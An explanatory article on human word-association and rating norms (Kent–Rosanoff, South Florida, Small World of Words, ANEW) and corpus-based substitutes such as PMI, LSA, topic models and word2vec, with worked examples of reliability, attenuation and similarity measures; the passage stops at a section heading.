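# Can corpus-derived word associations replace human ratings, and what does the answer imply for language models used as raters?

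## What do word-association norms and the semantic differential measure?

Word norms are tables of how people typically respond to words. Psychologists publish two main kinds. An association norm lists the words people give in response to another word, such as *chair* in response to *table*. A rating norm gives the average rating people assign to a word on a scale, for instance from unhappy to happy. Experimenters use both to choose their materials. For example, a memory researcher comparing pleasant with unpleasant words needs two lists that differ in pleasantness and little else. Programmers use rating norms to estimate the sentiment of whole texts.

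Collecting such tables takes hundreds or thousands of participants, and sometimes decades. Researchers have therefore tried to compute the same values from large bodies of text and, more recently, have asked language models to supply them. Whether either substitute is adequate depends on what the human data measure.

### Free association

In the free-association task, a researcher presents a word, called the cue, and the participant answers with the first word that comes to mind, called the response. Francis Galton was using a version of this task by 1883.

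Grace Kent and A. J. Rosanoff collected an early large set of word-association norms at a psychiatric hospital in New York State, because they wanted a standard of normal association to compare their patients with. *A Study of Association in Insanity* (1910) describes their procedure. The experimenter read out 100 words, one at a time, to a participant who sat facing away and answered each with a single word. They tested 1,000 people and counted every response. For example, 267 people answered *table* with *chair*, so the pair received a value of 26.7 percent.

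Earlier investigators had sorted associations by their logic (similarity, contrast, cause and so on), but even experienced observers could not agree on where a given pair belonged. Kent and Rosanoff point out that *health–wealth* fits under four headings, so they chose to count responses instead. Their tables give the percentage of people who made each association, which is 7.6 percent for *health–wealth*, 33.9 percent for *bath–water* and zero for *bath–ink*, which a patient produced. These percentages measure how common a connection is, but not why people make it. People's answers were surprisingly similar, with 800 of the 1,000 answering *dark* with one of seven words.

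Later projects kept the method and enlarged it.

| Norms | Collected | Cues | People per cue | Responses per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent and Rosanoff | published 1910 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus | 1968–1971 | 8,400 | 100 | 1 |
| University of South Florida | from 1973, published 2004 | 5,019 | 149 on average | 1 |
| Small World of Words, English | 2011–2018 | over 12,000 | 100 | up to 3 |
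| Small World of Words, German | 2012–2025 | 5,877 | 55 | up to 3 |

The South Florida norms began as a by-product of memory experiments. Douglas Nelson's group wanted to know how well one word would prompt the recall of another, so they needed to know how strongly people already connected the two. They guessed at first, and when they later collected norms to check, they found that they were often right "but just as often we were not" (Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*). At least for this purpose, a psychologist's intuition about words was a poor substitute for asking people.

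The usual measure in these norms is associative strength, the share of participants who give a particular response to a particular cue:

strength = number of people who gave the response / number of people who saw the cue

In the South Florida data, 143 people saw *ability* and 17 of them wrote *capability*. The strength from *ability* to *capability* is 17/143, or .119. In the other direction, 35 of the 124 people who saw *capability* wrote *ability*, which gives .282. Strength has a direction, then, and one direction is a bad guide to the other: across 63,619 pairs the two correlated at only .29. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a perfect straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.)

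Two words can also be linked indirectly, through a third. *Ability* leads to *competence* with a strength of .06, and *competence* leads to *capability* with a strength of .08. Nelson and his colleagues multiply these to get a mediated strength of .0048 from *ability* to *capability*. If a pair has several intermediate words, they add the products.

The figure of .119 describes a group, not the strength of an association in one person's memory. Each of the 143 participants saw *ability* once and gave one answer, so the same figure could arise if everyone had about a 12 percent chance of writing *capability*, or if 17 people would always write it and the other 126 never would. Nelson and colleagues warn that although 43 percent of people answer *book* with *read* and 5.5 percent with *study*, this is good evidence only that *read* is the stronger associate, not that it is eight times as strong.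 They also note that the index comes without a measure of spread. Treating each participant as an independent draw gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. For *ability–capability* the standard error is then the square root of .119 × .881 / 143, or about .027, so a second group of the same size could easily produce .09 or .15.

Asking for only one response detects weak associations poorly. In the English Small World of Words data, 85 percent of people answer *brewery* with *beer*, so their first responses reveal little about their other associations. The project therefore asks for three responses. However, Nelson, McEvoy and Dennis (2000), in *What is free association and what does it measure?*, had participants give two responses and found that first responses alone produced more stable estimates. The second responses added new associates, but weak ones. A later response may also be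 a reaction to an earlier one. People who have just answered *sun* with *moon* are more likely to continue with *star*. The English data contain strong evidence of this chaining in about 1 percent of the possible sequences and moderate evidence in another 19 percent, though some of the moderate evidence is probably an artefact of the test.

Which design is better depends on what the norms are for. First responses work well for finding the strongest associate of each word. To measure how similar two words are, researchers can compare their full sets of responses. Similarity scores from all three responses matched people's direct judgments of word pairs somewhat better than scores from first responses alone. A score that also counted indirect paths through the network of associations did best, with an average correlation of .81 over seven sets of judgments. Most of the scores did worst on the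 one set where the instructions told people to judge similarity and ignore mere relatedness. Associations mix the two, linking words like *coffee* and *cup* that are closely related but not similar.

Word-association norms also depend on who answers. Florida students mostly answered *apple* with *red* and *orange*, and seldom with *tree* or *pie*. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this is because some of them had never seen an apple tree, and they found substantial differences between their own values and the British ones from Edinburgh. Small World of Words now collects data in 20 languages from volunteers on the internet, who are not a random sample either. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) report that 71 percent of their participants were women and that 65 percent of those who gave their education had a higher-education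 degree, compared with 33 percent of adults in Germany. A text-based estimate that matches human associations therefore matches those of the particular group sampled.

### The semantic differential

The semantic differential fixes the possible answers in advance, whereas free association lets people say anything. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum's *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957) describes it as a general technique that researchers can adapt to many problems, with no single official form. Participants rate a concept, such as *thunderstorm*, on a series of scales between opposite adjectives like good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Each scale usually has seven steps, with a neutral midpoint.

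Many of the dozens of scales overlap, since people who rate a concept as good also tend to rate it as nice and pleasant. Osgood's group used factor analysis to find how many separate things the scales measured. This method takes the correlations between every pair of scales, across all concepts and raters, and looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would reproduce them. A scale's correlation with a dimension is called its loading, and researchers name each dimension after the scales with high loadings.

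Three dimensions appeared repeatedly, namely evaluation, potency and activity (EPA). EduTechWiki's *Semantic differential scale* quotes the sociologist David Heise's list of the adjectives that define them: good and nice against bad and awful for evaluation, powerful and big against powerless and little for potency, and fast, noisy and active against slow, quiet and inactive for activity. In the first large analysis in the 1957 book, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales. Evaluation accounted for about 34 percent of the total variance in the ratings, potency for about 8 percent and activity for about 6 percent. The remaining variance, roughly half, came from the particular scales, disagreement between raters and noise.

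Here is what a profile for *thunderstorm* might look like, with invented averages on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Scale | Dimension | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| bad (−3) to good (+3) | evaluation | −0.8 |
| awful to nice | evaluation | −1.2 |
| powerless to powerful | potency | +2.6 |
| little to big | potency | +2.2 |
| slow to fast | activity | +1.6 |
| quiet to noisy | activity | +2.7 |
| inactive to active | activity | +2.3 |

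Averaging within each dimension gives *thunderstorm* an evaluation of −1.0 (somewhat bad), a potency of +2.4 (very strong) and an activity of +2.2 (very active). These scores are coordinates in a three-dimensional space, so we can calculate the distance between two words. If *lullaby* scored +2.0, −1.0 and −1.8, its distance from *thunderstorm* would be √(3.0² + 3.4² + 4.0²), or about 6.0.

The semantic differential measures connotation, the feeling a word carries, and its three numbers contain very little information about what the word refers to. *Thunderstorm* might score close to *riot* or *chainsaw*, even though a dictionary would define them very differently.

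Osgood and his collaborators later tested the technique in about 30 language communities and found the same three dimensions. Other researchers, using different sets of scales, have found further dimensions, such as how typical, real or complex a thing seems, so the number of dimensions depends partly on which adjectives are chosen. An adjective pair can also belong to different dimensions depending on what is being rated. For example, *hot–cold* means something different when people rate a soup than when they rate a person.

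### From EPA to valence, arousal and dominance

Most rating norms for words now use three related scales. Valence is how pleasant a word is, arousal is how exciting it is, and dominance is how much in control it makes a person feel. Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), from 1999, covered 1,034 words and was the standard source for more than a decade. In 2012 another group extended the list to 13,915 words. Their usable data came from 1,827 raters, whom they recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and paid 75 cents for a list of about 350 words. Each word received roughly 20 to 30 ratings on each scale, which ran from 1 to 9.

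Valence is roughly the same as evaluation, but dominance and arousal differ more from potency and activity, even though researchers often treat all three scales as modern names for evaluation, potency and activity (EPA). The difference comes from the instructions. In a semantic differential, people judge the concept, such as whether a thunderstorm is strong. Under ANEW-style instructions, they judge whether they felt excited or calm, and controlled or in control, while reading the word. A *thunderstorm* is high in potency, but a person who imagines standing in one may well feel little control and so give it a low dominance rating. Arousal and activity are closer, since fast and noisy things tend to excite people, though an insult can be arousing without being fast.

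The ratings also don't behave like three independent dimensions. In the 13,915-word norms, dominance rose steadily with valence, strongly enough for the researchers who collected the ratings to doubt that the two are separate. Arousal had a U-shaped relation to valence. It rose with valence among pleasant words (*r* = .27) and fell with valence among unpleasant ones (*r* = −.29), so very pleasant and very unpleasant words were both rated as more arousing than neutral ones. A method that seems to predict dominance well may therefore only be predicting pleasantness, which is worth checking before crediting the method with predicting dominance.

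### Distributions and means

The two kinds of norm also differ in the form of their data. An association norm records how often people gave each response to each cue. Aeschbach and colleagues' German table has 5,877 rows, one per cue, and 85,227 columns, one per distinct response, with a count in each cell. More than half of the distinct responses occur only once in the data set, and these make up less than 6 percent of all answers. Nelson and colleagues first took such one-off answers for nonsense. They later decided that most of them make sense but are unstable, because a new group of participants would give different ones.

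Rating norms usually give each word's mean rating and perhaps a standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean. The mean alone can hide disagreement. A word's mean is 5 if ten people all rate it 5, but also if five rate it 1 and five rate it 9, even though nobody in the second group thinks it is neutral. In the 13,915-word norms, the standard deviation averaged 1.68 points for valence and 2.30 for arousal on a nine-point scale. Ratings of swear words, taboo words and sexual terms were unusually scattered on both measures, partly because men and women rated them differently.

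A substitute for a rating norm thus has one value to match per word, while a substitute for an association norm has to produce the right responses to each cue, in the right proportions and with about the right amount of variety. A substitute for an association norm can name the top response to every cue and still be badly wrong about the other responses.

Nelson and colleagues considered having people rate how related two words are, but preferred free association. A relatedness rating has no direction, so it cannot distinguish *ability–capability* from *capability–ability*. It also depends on the other pairs in the list, so a moderately related pair gets a lower rating among closely related pairs than in a mixed list. These are good reasons to avoid rating pairs, but they mostly don't apply to ratings of single words.

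### Reliability, and what noise does to a correlation

To judge how well a substitute matches human data, researchers first need to know how reliable the human data are. *Empirical Assessment of Attitudes* (Bardo, Bardo and Steiber, 1980) describes a method as reliable if it gives consistent observations when researchers apply it to a group under specified conditions. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurement with the same people on another day, or with different people.

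With word ratings the common approach is to split the raters at random into two halves, compute each word's mean in each half, and correlate the two sets of means. This split-half correlation is too pessimistic about the full norms, because each half has only half the raters and is therefore noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

reliability of the full set = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at .80, the full set has a reliability of 1.60/1.80, or about .89.

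The formula follows from splitting the variance of a half-sample's means into a true part, T, and an error part, E. Two random halves share T and have independent errors, so they correlate at T/(T + E). Averaging the halves leaves T unchanged and cuts the error variance to E/2, so the reliability is T/(T + E/2). Setting T to *r* and E to 1 − *r* gives 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

The split-half figures for the 13,915-word norms were .914 for valence, .770 for dominance and .689 for arousal, so people agree far more about how pleasant a word is than about how exciting it is. In the same norms, the arousal ratings of different gender, age and education groups correlated at .47 to .52. How much these groups differ depends on whether .689 is the raw correlation between halves or has been corrected to estimate the reliability of the full norms. If it is raw, the full arousal norms have a reliability of about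 .82, and the groups differ substantially, because their ratings correlate well below the .689 found for random halves. If it is already corrected, random halves would correlate at only about .53, roughly the same as the demographic groups, so the groups hardly differ.

Two sensible data-cleaning steps also raised the agreement among the ratings kept in these norms. The first dropped raters whose answers correlated below .10 with the average. The second reversed the ratings in the 9 percent of lists that correlated negatively with the average, on the assumption that those raters had misread the direction of the scale.

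Noise in the human data lowers every correlation with them, and psychologists call this attenuation. Suppose that a text-based estimate correlates at .60 with a set of human ratings, and that the ratings have a reliability of .64. (These numbers are invented.) The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

.60 / √.64 = .60 / .80 = .75

The .80 is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor of the true averages could expect to reach with ratings this noisy. An estimate that scores .60 is therefore better than it seems, since the best score it could expect was .80, not 1. If the other measure is noisy as well, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

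The corrected .75 estimates how the text-based values would correlate with the average of an unlimited number of raters from the same pool. It is easy to misuse because nobody has that average, and the correction does not improve the text-based values a researcher would use in a study. Any error in the reliability estimate also affects the corrected correlation. With a reliability of .64 and an observed correlation of .85, the correction gives 1.06, which is impossible and suggests that the reliability estimate was too low or the sample was small. Split-half reliability accounts only for chance differences in which raters took part. If everyone misunderstood the instructions in the same way, the halves would still agree closely.

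### Correlating, measuring the same thing, and being interchangeable

That last problem concerns validity, which is whether a measure captures what its users think it captures. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid. When one measure substitutes for another, it helps to distinguish three claims that people often confuse.

The weakest claim is that the substitute correlates with human ratings, because a variable can correlate with ratings without measuring the same thing. In the 13,915-word norms, pleasant words tend to be more frequent (*r* = .18) and people tend to learn them younger (*r* = −.23), but word frequency is not a measure of pleasantness. Even a stronger correlation would not by itself show that the substitute measures what the ratings measure.

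A stronger claim is that the substitute measures the same construct, or underlying property, as the human measure. A high correlation between the two is some evidence for this. Better evidence is that the substitute also predicts the other things the human measure predicts, and doesn't correlate with things it should be independent of. Association norms are trusted partly because they predict how well people recall words from cues. For a text-based dominance score, an obvious test is whether it still predicts human dominance ratings among words of equal valence.

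Interchangeability is the strongest claim. It holds when a researcher can replace one measure with the other and reach the same conclusions. Two measures of the same construct may not be interchangeable, even if they correlate perfectly. If people give three words mean valences of 2, 5 and 8, and a substitute gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1. But a researcher who defines negative words as those below 4 would find one in the human norms and none in the substitute. Interchangeability also depends on the use, since the same substitute would work well for ranking the three words.

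Association poses an extra difficulty because psychologists have not agreed on how to measure its true strength. De Deyne and Storms (2008) note that researchers can use word associations as a gold standard for checking other measures of how close two words are. In *The University of South Florida Free Association, Rhyme, and Word Fragment Norms*, Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber (2004) were more cautious about their own norms. They wrote that the best procedure for measuring the strength between two words "remains to be determined", and they listed counts of how often words occur together in text among the alternatives to free association.

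## How is semantic association computed from a corpus?

Counting how often words occur together in text, one of the alternatives Nelson and colleagues listed, has since grown into a family of methods. These methods rely on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this the distributional hypothesis and illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in the same contexts. A program with no knowledge of vegetables can reach the same result by counting the words around *ongchoi*.

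### Occurring together and occurring in similar contexts

Two words can be related in a corpus because they often occur side by side, as *bread* and *butter* do, or because they occur in similar contexts. *Bread* and *toast* are related mainly in the second way, since both occur near words such as *butter*, *jam* and *breakfast*, and they would be related even if they never shared a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin call the first kind of relation first-order co-occurrence and the second kind second-order co-occurrence.

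Hofmann, Biemann and colleagues, in *Simple co-occurrence statistics reproducibly predict association ratings* (2018), computed both kinds of measure from 43 million German sentences. For direct co-occurrence, they tested whether two words share sentences more often than their separate frequencies predict, and gave the pair a zero unless the excess was statistically reliable. For similarity of contexts, they listed the 1,000 strongest associates of each word and counted how many appeared on both lists. *Red* and *blue* are similar by this measure because both occur with words like *dress*, *car* and *bright*.

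People's free associations include both kinds. Given the word *apple*, some of the Florida students answered *red*, which describes apples, and others answered *orange*, which occurs in similar contexts. A measure of only one kind is therefore likely to miss some of the associations people give.

### Pointwise mutual information

In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), the linguist Kenneth Church and the lexicographer Patrick Hanks proposed computing association norms from text. They wanted norms for tens of thousands of words and considered the usual way of collecting them "both costly and unreliable".

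Raw counts are not enough for this. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, *nurses* followed *doctors* within a five-word window 30 times, but *a* preceded *doctors* 41 times. *A* is near everything, since it occurs 284,690 times in that corpus, against 241 for *nurses*. Church and Hanks therefore compared how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is now called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

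PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a text window, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding both. Suppose that in 1,000,000 windows one word occurs in 1,000, another in 2,000, and both in 40. If the words were independent, they would share 1,000,000 × .001 × .002 = 2 windows. They share 20 times as many, so their PMI is log₂(20), or 4.32. A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and each extra point doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences.

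On the news corpus, the pair *doctors* and *nurses* scored 10.7, while the pair *a* and *doctors* scored 0.95. Church and Hanks's counting method adds 2 to every score, so *a* and *doctors* occurred together less often than they would by chance. The five words most associated with *doctor* or *doctors* were *dentists*, *nurses*, *treating*, *treat* and *hospitals*. In a set of human norms from 1964, the most common responses to *doctor* were *nurse*, *sick*, *health*, *medicine* and *hospital*.

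The two lists are clearly about the same thing, but it is odd that *dentists* ranks first. It followed *doctors* only 8 times, against 30 for *nurses*. It scored higher because it occurred only 44 times in the whole corpus, so 8 co-occurrences were far more than expected by chance. PMI is generally biased towards rare words, unlike associative strength, which is high for a rare word only if many people say it. Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer. A later correction raises the probability of each context word to the power of 0.75 before computing PMI. This treats rare words as slightly more common than they are, which lowers their scores.

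Church and Hanks called their measure more objective than asking people. Counting the same text twice gives the same numbers, but someone has to choose the text and the window width. A corpus is a sample of writers, just as a norm is a sample of participants. In news text from 1987, the words most strongly associated with a preceding *save* included *forests*, *$1.2* and *lives*. Church and Hanks accepted that these findings might be true only of "1987 American journalese".

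### Comparing whole contexts

Church and Hanks also pointed out that their score could not show the similarity between *picture* and *photograph*. Researchers find such similarities by comparing all the neighbours of one word with all the neighbours of the other.

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context word, and count how often the two occur within, say, four words of each other. They then convert each count to pointwise mutual information (PMI) and replace negative values with zero, because those are too hard to estimate. The result is called positive PMI (PPMI). For example, if two words each occur 10 times per million, they would occur together by chance in about one in ten billion word pairs, and a corpus of ordinary size is too small to reveal that they occur together less often than that.

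These Wikipedia counts, with PPMI in brackets, come from the 2024 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. The PPMI values are calculated as if these four words and five contexts were the entire corpus.

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 (0) | 8 (0) | 9 (0) | 442 (4.38) | 25 (3.30) |
| strawberry | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 60 (4.10) | 19 (5.51) |
| digital | 1,670 (0.18) | 1,683 (0.01) | 85 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) |
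| information | 3,325 (0.02) | 3,982 (0.09) | 378 (0.28) | 5 (0) | 13 (0) |

Each row is a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per column. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (|v| × |w|)

The top line, called the dot product, multiplies the vectors column by column and adds the results. |v| and |w| are the lengths of the arrows, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Dividing by them prevents frequent words from seeming similar to everything merely because their counts are large. For *cherry* and *strawberry* the PPMI values give

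(4.38 × 4.10 + 3.30 × 5.51) / (5.48 × 6.87) = .96

which is close to the maximum of 1. *Cherry* and *digital* have no positive column in common, so their cosine is 0.

*Digital* and *information* come out at only about .08, even though their raw counts look alike. The score is low because the table is small. The two words supply 95 percent of its counts, so *computer* and *data* occur with them about as often as chance predicts. PMI always depends on what else is in the corpus, so the same counts would be well above chance in a full table with tens of thousands of words.

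The width of the window also affects which words come out as similar. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the most similar words were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*. With five, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, characters in the same books. The most similar words tend to be of the same type when the window is narrow and on the same topic when it is wide.

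### Latent semantic analysis

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which dates from around 1990, compresses the table before comparing its rows. The columns are usually documents rather than context words. Turney and Littman describe the steps in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003). The analyst counts each word in each document and gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. Singular value decomposition then finds the smaller set of dimensions that reproduces the table as closely as possible, much as factor analysis does with rating scales. The analyst usually keeps about 300 dimensions and computes cosines between the compressed rows.

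A tiny invented example shows what the compression does. *Car* occurs only in document A, *automobile* only in document B, and *engine* in both.

| | A, original | B, original | A, compressed | B, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| automobile | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| engine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the original table, *car* and *automobile* have a cosine of 0 because they never share a document. In the best one-dimensional approximation, shown in the right-hand columns, their cosine is 1 because both occur with *engine*. This example is extreme, since a single dimension gives all three words the same direction. With 300 dimensions, the same process merges words only partially, but it can also blur distinctions that matter.

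### Topic models

LSA gives each word one position in space, which is awkward for a word with two meanings, like *bank*. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), start from the same counts of words in documents but describe them with topics, which are probability distributions over words. One topic might give high probabilities to *federal* and *reserve*, and another to *woods* and *stream*. *Bank* can be likely in both. The model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and a statistical procedure searches for the topics that best account for the documents.

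The score for a pair of words is then the predicted probability of one word given that the other has occurred. This fits an earlier proposal in *Prediction and Semantic Association* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2002) that association results from trying to predict which concepts are likely to come up in a context, which in free association is the cue.

Suppose there are just two topics, finance and countryside, and they are equally common. (These numbers are invented.) *Bank* has a probability of .04 in finance and .01 in countryside, so an occurrence of *bank* points to finance with a probability of .04/.05, or .8, and to countryside with .2. *Stream* has a probability of .02 in countryside and never occurs in finance. Then:

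P(stream | bank) = .8 × 0 + .2 × .02 = .004

P(bank | stream) = 0 × .04 + 1 × .01 = .01

The two directions differ, as they do in human norms.

### Word2vec

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues published in 2013, learns its vectors by predicting neighbours, without first building a table of counts. In its skip-gram version, every word begins with two random vectors, one for when it is the target and one for when it is a neighbour. The program then goes through the corpus. When it reaches *apricot jam*, it takes *apricot* and *jam* as a real pair, and makes up some false pairs by combining *apricot* with random words such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. It estimates the probability that a pair is real from the dot product of the target vector w and the neighbour vector c:

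P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

A dot product of 2 gives a probability of .88, and a dot product of −2 gives .12. After each estimate, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for *apricot* and *jam* and lower it for *apricot* and *Tolstoy*. Words with similar neighbours gradually get similar vectors because training moves them towards the same neighbour vectors.

Researchers discard the predictions and use the target vectors, which typically have 50 to 1,000 numbers each, as word embeddings. Some instead add each word's target and neighbour vectors together. The cosine between two target vectors measures whether the words have similar neighbours. The dot product of a target vector with a neighbour vector captures the link between words that are neighbours of each other, such as *apricot* and *jam*, so discarding the neighbour vectors loses part of what the program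 learned about direct co-occurrence.

Predicting and counting are more similar than they seem. Jurafsky and Martin cite a mathematical result that word2vec implicitly optimises a function of a PPMI-weighted table. GloVe, another widely used method, fits its vectors directly to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts.

Word2vec starts from random vectors and chooses its false pairs at random, so two runs on the same text can give different results. A few documents can also strongly influence the results. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend training several sets of embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results. Researchers can measure the reliability of these estimates, as they can for human norms.

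### Which scores have a direction?

People's associations between two words are often stronger in one direction than the other, as with *ability* and *capability*. Many of the text-based scores can't reproduce this difference.

| Method | What it counts or predicts | Usual score | Does the score have a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | how often two words occur together, relative to chance | logarithm of a ratio | no, unless the counts depend on word order |
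| PPMI vectors | the same, for every context word | cosine | no |
| LSA | how often words occur in each document | cosine | no |
| Topic model | which words will occur, given the topics | conditional probability | yes |
| Word2vec | which words occur near each other | cosine | no, but a conditional probability computed from the vectors does |

Church and Hanks kept track of word order, so their version of PMI depends on which word comes first. In 44 million words of news from 1988, *bread* came before *butter* 15 times and after it once. This difference reflects the fixed phrase *bread and butter*, and doesn't show whether *bread* brings *butter* to mind more readily than the reverse.

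Conditional probability matches associative strength more closely because its formula has the same form, with windows in place of participants. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 windows, 40 of the 1,000 windows with the rarer word also contain the more common one, which gives .04. In the other direction, 40 of the 2,000 windows with the more common word also contain the rarer one, which gives .02.

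Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, also computed a conditional probability from word2vec and GloVe vectors. They raised *e* to the power of the dot product of the cue and the response, then divided by the sum of the same quantity over every word in the vocabulary. The dot product is the same in both directions, but the probability can differ because the sum depends on the cue. A cue that is close to many words has a larger sum, which lowers the probability of each response.

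With window counts, the ratio between the two directions always equals the ratio of the two words' frequencies. For example, .04 is twice .02 because one word occurs in 2,000 windows and the other in 1,000. In the topic example, *bank* has an overall probability of .025 and *stream* of .01, so the two directions again differ by a factor of 2.5. The association is therefore always stronger from the rarer word to the more common one, but people's answers need not follow this rule.

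Cosines also can't represent two words as unrelated if both are very close to a third. *Asteroid* is closely associated with *belt*, and *belt* with *buckle*, but *asteroid* has little to do with *buckle*. If the first two pairs each had a cosine of .9, each angle would be about 26 degrees. The angle between *asteroid* and *buckle* could then be at most about 52 degrees, so their cosine would be at least .62. A topic model can avoid this by giving *belt* a high probability in two separate topics.

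### Turning similarity into a rating

None of these scores is a rating, because knowing that two words are similar doesn't tell us whether either is pleasant. Antonyms such as *good* and *bad* make this worse because they also tend to be strongly associated. To get a rating from similarities, researchers need some words whose position on the scale they already know or are willing to assume. They use these words in three main ways.

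One way to estimate an unrated word's rating is to average the ratings of its nearest rated neighbours. If its three closest rated words have valences of 7.8, 7.1 and 6.4, its estimated valence is their mean, 7.1. Estimating ratings for unrated words from rated ones is called extrapolation. Bestgen and Vincze (2012), in *Checking and bootstrapping lexical norms by means of word similarity indexes*, applied this method to the ANEW ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, and to norms for how concrete words are and how easily people can picture them. They ran LSA on about 12 million words of school and college reading and used the 30 nearest rated neighbours to estimate ratings for 17,350 words. To test the method, they estimated ratings for words that already had them, excluding each word from its own neighbours.

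The method uses the same neighbours for every scale, and only their ratings change. If a word's neighbours are all pleasant but differ widely in arousal, the method will give a sensible valence and an arousal near the middle of the scale. Averaging also pulls extreme values toward the middle. The most pleasant word in a set of norms will always get an estimate that is too low, because every other word in the norms has a lower rating. The estimates can therefore have a narrower range than the human ratings even when they put the words in nearly the right order.

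A second procedure compares a word with a few positive and negative reference words. Turney and Littman used seven positive words (*good*, *nice*, *excellent*, *positive*, *fortunate*, *correct* and *superior*) and seven negative ones (*bad*, *nasty*, *poor*, *negative*, *unfortunate*, *wrong* and *inferior*). A word's score is its total association with the positive words minus its total association with the negative ones. The sign of the score shows whether the word is positive or negative, and the size shows how strongly.

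The association can be PMI or an LSA cosine. For PMI, Turney and Littman sent queries to the search engine AltaVista, which then covered about 350 million English web pages and could find pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other. Here is an invented example with just one reference word on each side. A word appears near *good* on 300 pages and near *bad* on 50, while *good* appears on 1,000,000 pages in total and *bad* on 500,000. The score is

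log₂ [ (300/1,000,000) / (50/500,000) ] = log₂(3) = 1.58

The word's own frequency cancels out because it appears in both PMI values. This removes one source of PMI's bias towards rare words, although the counts for a rare word are still noisy.

The third procedure draws a line between opposite adjectives and finds where each word falls along it. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) did this with GloVe vectors in *Semantic projection*. They made a scale for size by subtracting the vector for *small* from the vector for *large*, and placed *horse* on it by taking the dot product of its vector with that difference. In an invented two-dimensional space where *small* is (1, 1) and *large* is (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing the dot product by this length gives a *horse* at (3, 3) a score of (3×3 + 4×3)/5 = 4.2 and a *mouse* at (1, 0.5) a score of (3×1 + 4×0.5)/5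 = 1.0.

This is a semantic-differential scale computed from text. The adjectives mark its two ends, and the word's vector determines its position, whereas Osgood's participants marked one of seven steps. Grand and colleagues matched the human task to the computed scale by asking people to rate the same items on a slider with the same words at its ends. Projection also separates kinds of similarity that a single cosine combines. *Dolphin* and *alligator* can be close on the size line and far apart on the danger line.

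The choice of adjectives matters a good deal. Grand and colleagues used three words at each end, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine possible lines. The average cosine between each line and the mean of the other eight was .53. This is far higher than the average of .10 between lines for different features, but low enough that *large–small* and *huge–tiny* would rank some animals differently. Osgood's group had a similar reason to average several scales for each dimension.

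Projection and the reference-word procedure are closely related, because a word's dot product with *good* minus its dot product with *bad* equals its dot product with the difference *good* − *bad*. If all the vectors have the same length, subtracting cosines ranks words exactly as projection does. The two procedures differ more when the associations come from PMI, which measures direct co-occurrence.

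### What people still have to supply

The nearest-neighbour procedure needs human ratings to start, usually for hundreds of words. The other two need only a handful of words, which people have to choose. In *Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Orientation from a Hundred-Billion-Word Corpus* (2002), Turney and Littman wrote that they picked their fourteen reference words by intuition. They also argued that these words define positive and negative rather than train the method. That is a fair description, but it means the definition depends on human judgment. A researcher who picked fourteen other words would measure something slightly different.

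Good reference words are also easier to find for some scales than for others. When Bestgen and Vincze reviewed the field, they knew of only one proposal for scales other than valence. It used *strong* and *weak* for potency, and *active* and *passive* for activity. Their own procedure needs no reference words and can work for any scale on which people have already rated enough words, as long as similar words tend to get similar ratings.

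Reference-word scores and projections are also in arbitrary units. Scores such as 1.58 or 4.2 can rank words, but they are not positions on ANEW's 1-to-9 scale. To convert them, a researcher has to fit them to human ratings, so even these procedures need human ratings to replace a rating norm.

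## Do text statistics predict the words people associate?

An old theory in psychology implies that text statistics should predict word associations. William James held in 1890 that things we experience together become linked in the mind, so that thinking of one tends to bring back the other. If this contiguity theory applies to words, people answer *bread* with *butter* because they have often heard and read the two together, and counting how often words occur together in text should predict people's answers. Cognitive psychologists later rejected the theory, arguing that people produce associations by drawing on structured knowledge of what words mean, which counting alone may not capture.

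### The case for contiguity

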